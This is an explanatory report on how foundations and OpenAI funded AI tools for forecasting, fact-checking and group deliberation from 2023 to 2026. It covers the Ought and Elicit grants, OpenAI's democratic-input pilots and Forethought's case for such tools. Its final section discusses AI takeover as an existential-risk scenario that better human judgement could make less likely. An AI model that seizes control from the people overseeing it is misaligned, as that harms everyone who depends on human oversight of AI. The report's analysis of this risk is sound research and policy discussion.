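# Philanthropic and fellowship programmes for AI tools that support human reasoning, 2023 to 2026

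## What these programmes pay for, and where funding stood before 2023

"AI for epistemics" refers to AI tools, and research on them, meant to help people form accurate beliefs and reason well, alone or in groups. Between 2023 and 2026, a handful of foundations and nonprofits, including the charity behind the AI company OpenAI, paid people to build such tools. Some funders expected better reasoning to lower the risks from AI, while others cared more about public debate or how groups make decisions.

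### Kinds of tool

A reasoning tool takes a question, claim, text or discussion and returns something that helps a person think about it, such as a probability or a list of sources. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes many of these tools in its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026.

Forecasting tools mostly serve judgmental forecasting, in which people use their judgment to assign probabilities to future events because no statistical model gives a definitive answer. Some return only a probability. With SquiggleAI, one of Coefficient Giving's examples, the user describes something to estimate, and a language model writes a short program in which each uncertain input is a range of values with probabilities attached. Running the program gives an estimate and its uncertainty. Someone who doubts the result can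 find the input they dispute and change it.

A claim checker takes a statement, searches for sources, looks up the sources behind those, and then assesses whether the evidence supports the statement. A similar tool, the fact tracer, reports where a claim or quotation first appeared. The Public Editor Project, which won a grant in 2022, aimed to combine human feedback with machine learning to label misinformation and reasoning errors in popular news articles.

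Argument mappers, which Coefficient Giving calls argument analyzers, break a text into premises, conclusions and the links between them. Suppose a council argues in a memo that its town should close the smaller library because visits have fallen. A mapper would list the conclusion and the stated premise, then add the unstated premise that visits are a good measure of a library's worth. It might also flag that the memo contains evidence only for the stated premise.

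Group decision tools serve several people at once. One design in Coefficient Giving's call reads a debate between people with opposing views and proposes bets they could make against each other. For example, it might propose that two economists who disagree about a tariff bet on the level of a particular price index on a particular date. Settling the terms would help them find out where they actually disagree. Other group tools use bridging, which favours statements that people who usually disagree both rate highly.

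All of these tools differ from AI agents, which pursue a goal by acting on the world, for instance by running code, sending messages or placing orders. A reasoning tool gives advice and leaves any action to a person. It may still do a lot of work unsupervised. For example, a fact tracer may follow a quotation through a dozen documents before anyone looks at the result. Coefficient Giving chose to fund reasoning tools partly because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to build agents but might not supply these tools by default. It also scoped its call to avoid rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities.

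### Four ways to buy the work

Funders have bought this work through four instruments.

| Instrument | What the funder buys | When the funder pays | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals (RFP), a public call that names the work wanted | A planned project that fits the call | After selection, before or during the work | The funder, once it has paid; rejected applicants lose the time they spent applying |
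| Fellowship | A person's time for a fixed term, often with mentors and peers | During the term | The funder for the stipend; the fellow for whatever happens when the term ends |
| Fast grant, a small award decided quickly | Usually a prototype due within months | Soon after a short application | The funder, though for a small sum |
| Prize | A finished result | After judging | The entrants, who work unpaid and mostly win nothing |

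The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried versions of most of these within a year. In its first public update, the Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in roughly four months. Its open call was similar to an RFP but broader. More than 1,700 people and groups applied within three weeks, and the fund funded 69 of them, or 4%. Staff found the process slow and estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. They had also hoped to attract founders from outside their circle, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in it.

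The fund's regranting programme came closer to fast grants, although some of its awards were large. More than 100 outsiders received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One approval took 24 hours, quickly enough for a law student to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy. The Future Fund calculated that regranting used less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but this excludes the hours of the regrantors, who did the searching and whom the fund also paid. The comparison is also little evidence of results, because in June 2022 it was too early to know how the projects would turn out.

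Prizes put the most risk on the people doing the work. In an extreme case, people who began entries for a Future Fund competition also bore the risk that the funder would fail. The fund announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI, with entries open until 23 December 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Nick Beckstead, who had just left the fund, wrote in a note added to the announcement that payment now seemed very unlikely.

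Grantees were also affected. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described researchers at leading universities who never received money the fund had promised, and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to. Payment in advance protects the person doing the work better than a prize does, but they may still have to return the money.

### Output, use and impact

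However it is funded, a project can succeed at three levels. Output means the team produced something, such as a prototype, dataset or paper. Use means people outside the team work with it. Impact means it improved a decision or a belief.

Evidence is harder to collect for use than for output, and hardest for impact. A working link is enough to show output. Showing use requires a count of users, preferably returning ones. Showing impact requires comparing the same people before and after using the tool, or two groups with and without it, and some way to tell whose beliefs were right. Coefficient Giving asked for experiments of this kind on how much better informed people are, "if at all", after using an AI model.

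A forecasting tool can be accurate without giving anyone a reason to act differently. The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. This measures only accuracy. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may matter a great deal, but most people have no clear reason to change their plans. Coefficient Giving's call therefore asked for forecasts that are relevant to decisions as well as accurate.

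Funders also face the question of a grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. A grant for a useful tool may have little counterfactual impact if another funder would have stepped in. The Future Fund thought this was true of the best grants its own staff had found.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought has the longest record of philanthropic funding for an AI reasoning tool before 2023. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the nonprofit to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Its main early backer was Open Philanthropy, whose *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a first grant of $525,000 in May 2018. A second, of $1,000,000 over two years, followed in November 2019, and *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third of $1,593,333 in January 2020. The three grants total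 $3,118,333.

Open Philanthropy filed all three grants under risks from advanced AI. It was interested in Ought's research on ways to divide thinking between people and algorithms so that the combined system would keep serving human interests even as the algorithms did more of the work. Ought called its line of research factored cognition, which meant cutting a hard question into pieces small enough for separate people or models to answer. In explaining the first grant, Open Philanthropy said it considered the research important and neglected, thought Stuhlmüller was ready to change course if problems appeared, and trusted the judgment of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was also giving Ought money.

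The plan for monitoring the grant was also modest. A programme officer would phone once a year to ask about hiring, research, implementation and testing, and whether other researchers were building on the work. For the time being, renewal would depend mainly on whether Open Philanthropy and its advisers found the research progress impressive. These checks were a reasonable start for a new laboratory with no product, but nearly all of them concerned output. Only the question about other researchers concerned use, and none covered whether anyone came to reason better.

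Ought then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts and organises information from them. Ought described its design as supervising the process of reasoning instead of the outcome, so that people can inspect the steps that lead to an answer. It argued that this would help with open-ended questions immediately and with AI alignment later. Other funders joined on similar grounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $542,000 for Ought from the investor Jaan Tallinn in the second half of 2021, and in 2022 the Future Fund gave $5 million for Elicit through a regrantor. According to a tally on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ought had received roughly $9 million in philanthropic funding from four sources by July 2022, more than half of it from the Future Fund.

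In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and most of Ought's staff moved there. According to Ought (2023), an independent three-member board that included Christiano made the decision with the help of an outside valuation. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for some years, though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits. The new company had raised $9 million in seed funding, about as much as the philanthropists had contributed.

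Elicit has built a widely used product, but there is less evidence of how much it benefits users. At the time of the split, Elicit counted more than 200,000 researchers using it every month. A later sales page, *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*, lists over 2 million total users and a search across 125 million papers. The page advertises savings of "up to 5 hours per week", with a footnote citing a survey in which 10% of respondents said they saved five hours or more. It also reports pilot projects in which research groups halved the cost of extracting data from papers. These are the company's own figures, and they measure time and money. Such savings are a real benefit, but the resulting literature reviews may be no more accurate, and the grants were ultimately meant to improve accuracy.

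### Forecasting money, and what fell between

Open Philanthropy's other early spending in this area went to human forecasters. In March 2016 it gave $500,000 to the psychologist Philip Tetlock (Open Philanthropy, *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*), whose research had identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate judgmental forecasts. In October 2021 it gave Tetlock's team a further $275,000 to plan a large forecasting tournament. Larger grants followed in 2022. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* records $5.5 million in May for Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6,305,675 over three years, awarded in December, for an institute where Tetlock is chief scientist. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari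 Tuna, who were Open Philanthropy's main donors for many years. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and said the new name reflected its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

One early grant funded something close to a group reasoning tool. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) describes a system that would reward good contributions to a policy debate or forecasting exercise and identify "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Tetlock led the work with the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman. The grant totalled $1,550,000, including $250,000 added in 2019, and covered development and early testing. The description doesn't mention AI, and people were to do both the arguing and the judging.

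These five forecasting grants total about $14.1 million, more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave Ought. Even forecasting had no programme of its own at Open Philanthropy until February 2024, when Tereick (2024) announced one in *New Grantmaking Program*. Before then, the AI governance team managed the grants.

The Future Fund had a heading for this field, "Epistemic Institutions", and by June 2022 had put about $8 million under it, roughly 6% of its total. Much of the fund's support in or near this field again went to human forecasting, including $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, which employs a team of expert forecasters. Public Editor, which received $500,000, was one of the few AI tools it funded. The $5 million for Elicit cannot have been counted under Epistemic Institutions, because the regranting programme that made the award reported only $4 million for that heading.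 The fund most likely classed the grant under AI, as Open Philanthropy had done with its own grants to Ought. AI tools for reasoning therefore received money before 2023, but mainly as a branch of AI safety research, and the funder behind the largest single grant had shut down by the end of 2022.

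## 2023: OpenAI's grants for democratic input into AI

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with group decision tools that would let the public decide what rules AI systems should follow.

OpenAI explained its reasons for the grants in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The law leaves open many questions about how a chatbot should behave, such as when it should criticise a public figure or whose outlook it should reflect by default. OpenAI held that no single person, company or country should dictate the answers. It also saw the grants as an early step towards public oversight of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and, eventually, of far more capable systems.

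Ought's funders wanted people and machines to reason better together, whereas OpenAI wanted decisions with a public mandate. A vote can supply a mandate even if the voters know little, but OpenAI's definition of a democratic process brought its aim closer to theirs. It required a broadly representative group to exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide by a transparent method. OpenAI used "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people come to understand each other's views and reconsider their own.

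### The call and the ten teams

The programme was in effect a request for proposals with the timetable of a fast grant. Teams had until 24 June to apply, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 14 July. Each winner then had 14 weeks, until 20 October, to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, release the code under an open-source licence and publish a report.

OpenAI supplied eight sample questions, including how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes and when it may give medical, financial or legal advice. Teams could also write their own. The questions all concerned model behaviour so that OpenAI could, in principle, change a model as a group recommended and compare it with the original. OpenAI said that progress on the democratic process mattered more than the answers.

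Reviewers were to weigh eight factors:

- how the team would evaluate its method, for example by participants' satisfaction or changes in polarisation
- protection against trolls and fake accounts
- inclusion of people from varied backgrounds
- influence for minority opinions
- fair moderation
- ability to run online with large numbers
- whether the results could guide action
- whether outsiders could understand and trust the process

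OpenAI acknowledged that working online would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). About 1% won, compared with 4% in the Future Fund's open call. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners, and found far more than ten qualified teams. The winning teams had members from 12 countries. A few teams already had some connection with the programme. In its call for applications, OpenAI thanked Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist who was on one winning team, and Aviv Ovadya, who advised another.

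OpenAI describes the ten projects in the guide to their shared code.

| Project | What the team built |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | A collection of hard cases for AI assistants, with judgements from experts and lay people to serve as precedents |
| Collective Dialogues | Large online dialogues that find points of agreement and turn them into policy guidelines |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small-group video calls with an AI facilitator |
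| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot that asks people about their values and arranges the answers in a "moral graph" for training models |
| Aligned | A platform where large groups write guidelines for models, using an algorithm like that of Community Notes, Twitter's crowd-written fact checks |
| Generative Social Choice | A method for condensing many free-text opinions into a few representative statements |
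| Inclusive.AI | A decision platform for underserved groups, whose members spread voting tokens across statements |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Linked online and in-person discussions of polarising topics, run by the Philippine news site Rappler |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African creatives for teaching AI systems about their work |
| Recursive Public | Connected rounds of public consultation, adapted from the Taiwanese project vTaiwan |

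### Generative Social Choice

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options. In the Brexit referendum, for example, voters could choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, and no compromise could win because none was on the ballot. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the options from what people had said in their own words.

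This makes it hard to offer the kind of guarantees that social choice theorists prove about voting rules, because nobody can prove much about a language model. Fish and colleagues therefore assumed a model that answers two kinds of query perfectly and proved what a process using it would achieve. They then measured how close a real model came to answering them perfectly.

The discriminative query takes one person's survey answers and a statement, and returns the rating that person would give the statement. The generative query takes a group of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. A larger *r* requires broader appeal. When *r* = 1, only one person needs to rate the statement highly, but when *r* equals the size of the group, the aim is a statement that everyone can accept.

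To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the process runs for *k* rounds. In each round, the generative query produces a statement aimed at *n*/*k* of the people who don't yet have one, with rounding where necessary. Discriminative queries then find the *n*/*k* people in this group who would rate the statement highest. The process assigns it to them and starts the next round without them.

Suppose five people are asked when a chatbot should give medical advice, and the aim is to produce two statements. Ana, Ben and Chloe want the chatbot to answer, with varying safeguards. Dev and Ella would mostly leave medicine to doctors. To keep the example small, the model can choose from only four statements, which each person would rate from 0 to 4.

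| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ella | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer, cite sources and say when to see a doctor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| B. Answer anything and cite sources | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| C. Give first aid advice in an emergency, otherwise refer to a doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| D. Be careful with medical information | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Five people divided by two statements is 2.5, so one statement will represent three people and the other two. In round one, the third-highest rating is 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D, so A wins and represents Ana, Ben and Chloe. Round two counts only Dev's and Ella's ratings. The lower of their two ratings is 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, so C wins and represents them.

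The final slate is statements A and C. Picking the two with the highest totals would have given A and B, leaving Dev and Ella with nothing they rated above 1. Choosing a single statement that all five could accept would have given D, which nobody dislikes but which gives a chatbot's designers almost no guidance.

Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires that people can be matched to statements, in equal numbers up to rounding, so that no large group shares a grievance. A group has a grievance if it contains at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but who each rate their own matched statement below that level. In the example, a grievance needs at least three people. Ben, Chloe and Ella are already matched to a statement they rate at the maximum of 4, which leaves only Ana and Dev, too few for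 a grievance.

The proof starts with any group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some alternative at level θ or higher. The whole group is still waiting at the start of the first round in which one of them leaves, so the generative query could return that alternative. The statement it does return must therefore be one that at least *n*/*k* people rate at θ or higher. The process removes the people who like this statement most, so the member who leaves also rates it at θ or higher, and the group has no grievance.

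A perfect generative query would have to take everyone's opinions as input, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails if each query covers somewhat fewer than *n*/*k* people. Even if a query can cover an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with *n*/*k* in the worst case. These worst cases are unusual, because they require almost any small set of people to have a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample of people is enough, and its size does not depend on *n*. The sample size does grow with the fourth power of *k*, which is 625 for five statements, multiplied by a measure of how complex opinions are. The result is therefore useful for a national consultation but not for a survey of 100 people, which is smaller than the sample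 required.

Unlike the perfect model, GPT-4 tended to write bland statements when given everyone's views in a single prompt, and its output changed with the wording of the prompt and the order in which people appeared. The team got better results by also prompting it with the views of smaller groups, including clusters of like-minded people. GPT-4 then predicted how participants would rate each candidate statement, and the process kept the best.

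The pilot took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The team surveyed 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, about how far chatbots should personalise their answers. The process reduced their replies to five statements, and a new sample of 100 residents rated the statements. The team matched each statement to an equal number of people from the second sample. Of these 100 people, 75 said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The two samples totalled 200 people, fewer than the 500 OpenAI had asked for, and the surveys ran after its October deadline.

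The score of 93 out of 100 is less impressive because few people would object to any of the five statements. Four are demands for privacy or for user control over data, and the other is that a chatbot should avoid giving false information. The matching was also chosen to fit people's ratings as well as possible, so the score shows that nearly everyone supported at least one statement on the slate, but not that a simpler method would have done worse.

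A later version of the paper includes a harder test, on abortion, with 100 US residents and GPT-4o. The model predicted ratings on a seven-point scale with an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also compared its slate of statements with another slate. At most six participants preferred any one statement on the other slate to the statement they were assigned from the team's slate. In the reverse comparison, up to 12 preferred one of the team's statements to the one they were assigned from the other slate. This is better evidence for the method than the 93% figure, but it still covers only one topic and a small sample.

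### Collective Dialogues

Generative Social Choice keeps several views separate, whereas the Collective Dialogues team wanted a single policy that people across political and demographic divides would support. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's process, which ran on Remesh, a platform made by the company where Konya works. In a dialogue, participants read background material, answer open questions in writing, and vote on one another's answers. No participant can vote on hundreds of answers, so a statistical model estimates the missing votes from the votes cast.

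The process had five steps:

1. A sample of 250 to 300 people discussed the issue.
2. Software picked out the answers with the broadest support, GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which clauses to keep.
3. Experts suggested corrections and pointed out gaps.
4. A second sample of the same size commented on the revised draft and gave reasons for and against it, and the organisers edited it again.
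5. A third sample, of 1,000 people, read the policy along with those reasons and voted.

Step two used bridging, in which the software scored each answer by its level of support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer supported by 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would score 40 and rank below an answer supported by 60% of each party.

The team ran the process three times with samples chosen to resemble the US population. Each run took about two weeks.

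| Guidelines for AI assistants on | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Support overall | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

Konya and colleagues picked vaccines as a stress test because the subject divides Americans politically. Under the resulting guidelines, an assistant should, for example, trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict. More than 70% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported each of the three policies. That is a strong result for a two-week process. The process was also much cheaper than a citizens' assembly, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But the quoted costs cover only recruiting participants, so a buyer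 would also have to pay for the organisers' time.

It is somewhat less clear what the voters were supporting. They had just read the team's background material and rated the policy clause by clause, and in the runs where the team checked, support was higher after the ratings than before. Deliberation may have raised support, or people may have warmed to the text after approving its parts one at a time. People can also agree with incompatible ideas. On one results screen from the vaccine dialogue, an estimated 55% agreed that an assistant should rely heavily on health authorities, and the same estimated share agreed that it should avoid the subject altogether.

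Konya and colleagues acknowledged that much depended on the organisers, who wrote the educational material, selected the clauses, decided which criticisms to act on, and found the experts through their own contacts. They also had no objective measure of policy quality. The closest they came was using GPT-4 to compare each clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but it rated most pairs of clauses and rights as unrelated. The team measured support for a text and trust in a process, but did not establish how a chatbot that followed the text would behave.

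### What OpenAI learned

In January 2024 OpenAI published its lessons from the ten projects. Many teams had found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Both pilots above took their measurements within a few days or weeks, so they could not show whether the same people would give the same answers a month later. OpenAI concluded that a process should either reach the values that people hold more firmly or repeat often enough to detect real changes. Participants in the Collective Dialogues seemed to agree about repetition. A clause asking for regular updates kept appearing, and on average 85% of people supported it.

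Most teams also struggled to recruit people with poor access to digital technology, and some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. These optimists also tended to approve more of AI models' behaviour in general, so an online sample may favour a permissive rule partly because it includes more of them. Language added to the difficulty. Rappler's team held discussions in the Philippines and found that speech recognition tools, such as OpenAI's Whisper, had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

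Polarised groups were hard to satisfy even when overall support was high. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. They strongly disagreed with the outcomes but were too few to affect a majority vote. Bridging between parties or age groups does not help such people if they are a small minority in every group. A slate of several statements might help, but only if they are numerous enough to earn one of the statements, which takes a fifth of the participants when the slate has five.

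Participants were also nervous about having AI write policy and wanted to know when a process used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that people trusted the process more when human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote, came between the model and the result. Two teams reported that taking part made people more likely to believe that the public could help to guide AI. Most tools in this field have not been shown to change beliefs at all. However, this belief was about the public's competence, and nobody tested whether participants learned more about medicine, war or vaccines.

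### After the grants

In the same announcement, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models. The team would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that used their prototypes to steer models. It was active by April 2024, when its product manager, Teddy Lee, gave a public talk on the work, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024).

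The work then shifted towards the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI has described since 2024 how it wants its models to behave. Around February 2025, when OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people and still described broader public input as something for the future.

The fullest result was OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed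 changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, deferred others and decided against the rest.

The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI pointed out that the ranking model was trained on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that had little to do with the Spec. In addition, all the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

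OpenAI had now carried out part of its first task, since public input had reached the rules for its models, though not yet through a standing system. There is much less sign that it carried out the second. The 2023 call had defined a democratic process as one that includes deliberation, but the 2025 participants ranked answers alone, without seeing anyone else's reasons. In its account of the exercise, OpenAI credits none of the ten grant projects. It also calls collective alignment a research effort and refers only to "the research team", without naming a Collective Alignment team, although Tyna Eloundou, who helped to write the 2023 call, was still among the main contributors.

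Eloundou also worked on the next output, a dataset that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released in *CoVal* in January 2026. It pairs contested prompts with the criteria that members of the public used to judge the answers, so researchers can see both which answer people preferred and why. Scores built from these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) named collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company was still investing in.

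Of the ten projects, Generative Social Choice has the clearest record of later work. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) added new guarantees and a tool called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), by other researchers, treats generative social choice as a field with several competing methods and proposes one that applies a fairness rule to each word or word fragment as the model writes. This is a good academic return on a $100,000 grant, though it shows use by researchers rather than by people with decisions to make.

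As of January 2025, the code repository that OpenAI (2023) created for all ten teams had not changed since 5 March 2024. This is weak evidence that the projects ended, since a team could easily continue elsewhere, as Procaccia's did.

### Who decides

One objection to the programme is that consultation without power changes nothing. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 call that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding". It also listed participation washing, which means using public involvement to make a decision look more democratic than it is, among the dangers that applicants should address.

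The argument is that OpenAI suggested the questions, helped to choose the teams and would decide what to do with the results. Nothing would change if the public agreed with the company, and the company could ignore any disagreement. Consultation could therefore affect its decisions only where OpenAI was undecided or willing to be persuaded, while the company could claim public approval everywhere else.

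In 2023 OpenAI had a reasonable reply, describing the projects as stepping stones that would complement government regulation, not replace it. A prototype should not bind anyone before people know whether it works. The pilots support this view, since it would have been rash to commit a company to five statements drawn from 100 people, or to clauses that a handful of organisers had selected. However, this defence weakens with time because a trial eventually has to lead to something.

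The objection is also too strong as it stands because OpenAI did change its rules in 2025 after asking the public. But some of the proposals only clarified unclear wording, since participants wanted what the Spec already intended. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy of instructions. Public input therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

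OpenAI had reasons for keeping a veto. Participants judged answers one at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political answer in a single conversation may not consider the effect of a model giving millions of them. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed such risks, along with safety policy and practical constraints. Yet the Collective Dialogues team had already combined expertise with public control by having experts revise the draft and then returning it to the public for a vote. In 2025, OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it conceded that the proposals might not match what people had meant. It also listed legitimacy as a limitation of the work, because people may find a largely automated process hard to interpret.

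A company can give up some control without accepting every result. It could promise in advance to adopt any guideline with enough support in every group, or to publish its reasons whenever it rejects one. In 2025 OpenAI did something close to the second option, though after the fact, when it released the participants' responses and described two areas where it had not followed them.

OpenAI has kept the final decision on its Model Spec inside the company. In March 2026 it said that any employee could propose a change to the Spec and that staff from across the company approved the final text. However, it credited many past changes to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". In a later post on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that the choice of values for AI "requires societal deliberation and collective input". It released the next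 major revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions.

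## 2024 and early 2025: the case that reasoning tools reduce AI risk

OpenAI paid for group decision tools because it wanted the public to have a say in how its models behave. In 2024 and early 2025, a few researchers gave another reason to build tools that help people reason. They argued that better reasoning would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover.

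Lukas Finnveden made the case in two essays. *Project ideas* (January 2024) set it out as the introduction to a list of projects that others could take up, and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024) gave a fuller version. The second essay was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for very capable AI. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt widened the argument to cover tools for negotiation and safety research.

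The argument has four steps:

1. AI will soon force people to make high-stakes decisions quickly, in situations that nobody has faced before.
2. Most of the possible catastrophes would result from mistakes, so better judgement would make them less likely.
3. Deliberate effort can bring some helpful tools forward, so that they arrive before the dangers they address.
4. Early tools and institutions shape habits and standards that last.

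### Avoidable mistakes

These writers mostly assume the decisions will come quickly. Finnveden wrote the January list for a world in which AI transforms society within about ten years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt open by calling rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, and go straight on to what people should do about it. A reader who expects slower change can reject the argument on this point, because people would then have more time to learn from experience.

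They argue that mistakes are the main danger. Hardly anyone with power wants AI to seize control, so if it does, the most likely reason is that somebody underestimated the risk. In the August essay for Forethought, Finnveden called such mistakes "unforced errors" and estimated roughly how much they matter. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. The essay applies the same reasoning to human extinction, because most powerful people oppose it and could probably stop any who don't from causing it.

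That estimate is a personal judgement about a world in which people already have accurate beliefs, which reasoning tools would first have to bring about. Finnveden thought that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs today and would not go away by themselves. A minister who has staked a career on a policy may never ask for a forecast of its results, or may ignore one. Halving the risk is therefore closer to an upper limit on what reasoning tools could achieve than to a prediction of what they will achieve.

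People can also understand a risk and take it anyway. The head of an AI company might think a new system has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, but still release it because a rival is about to release something similar. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt included coordination tools partly for this reason. They suggested AI negotiators that could search for agreements both sides prefer, and AI inspectors that could check whether a rival was keeping its promises, without leaking the rival's secrets.

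Forethought restated the case in February 2026 in the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, which compares humanity's approach to AI with landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without testing the air. The series describes about 20 tools that could make people less reliant on luck. One would answer questions about the future with a superforecaster's accuracy and be as easy to use as a web search. Another would show a speaker's record on a subject next to their latest claim about it. Forethought accepted that deep disagreements about values would remain even with all these tools, and that the challenges might still be too hard.

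### Bringing a tool forward

Finnveden considered it one of the best arguments against working on hard questions about AI now that AI could later help answer them. But Finnveden noted that this help might come too late, because AI might develop the abilities that cause a problem before it develops the ability to analyse it.

There is some reason to expect AI to become skilled at understanding the world only after it becomes skilled at building new technology. Current AI training methods work best where feedback is quick and clear, as it is in much of engineering, where a program that fails may simply crash. A policy analysis may take years to prove right or wrong, and people may still disagree about it then. It also draws on messier evidence and is more exposed to political bias. Finnveden suspected, without being confident, that it would be good for AI's skill at understanding the world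 to develop before its skill at building new technology.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt found it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. They thought the gain might be only weeks or months for tools that are fashionable or obviously profitable, but many months or even years for tools that investors overlook or find hard to picture.

They thought small gains could matter because AI was changing so fast. Its abilities could grow a lot in a few months, so a short speed-up could mean that a remedy appeared before a danger rather than after it. For example, a tool that finds errors in AI companies' safety reports would be much more useful if regulators had it before the first really dangerous model than if they got it soon afterwards.

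Forethought listed four ways to speed up a tool:

- collect the data it needs, such as a set of known decision-making errors, and write tests that measure its performance
- improve the software around an existing model, even if the next model makes this work obsolete
- persuade companies and governments to give the task more computing power
- remove obstacles outside the AI itself, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust

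The authors recommended that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up helpful applications of AI, rising in time to more than half. These applications include automated safety research and biosecurity as well as reasoning tools. This is still a large shift to base on a general argument about markets and technology. The essay gives no example of a charity or foundation that had already made a reasoning tool available earlier by a known amount of time.

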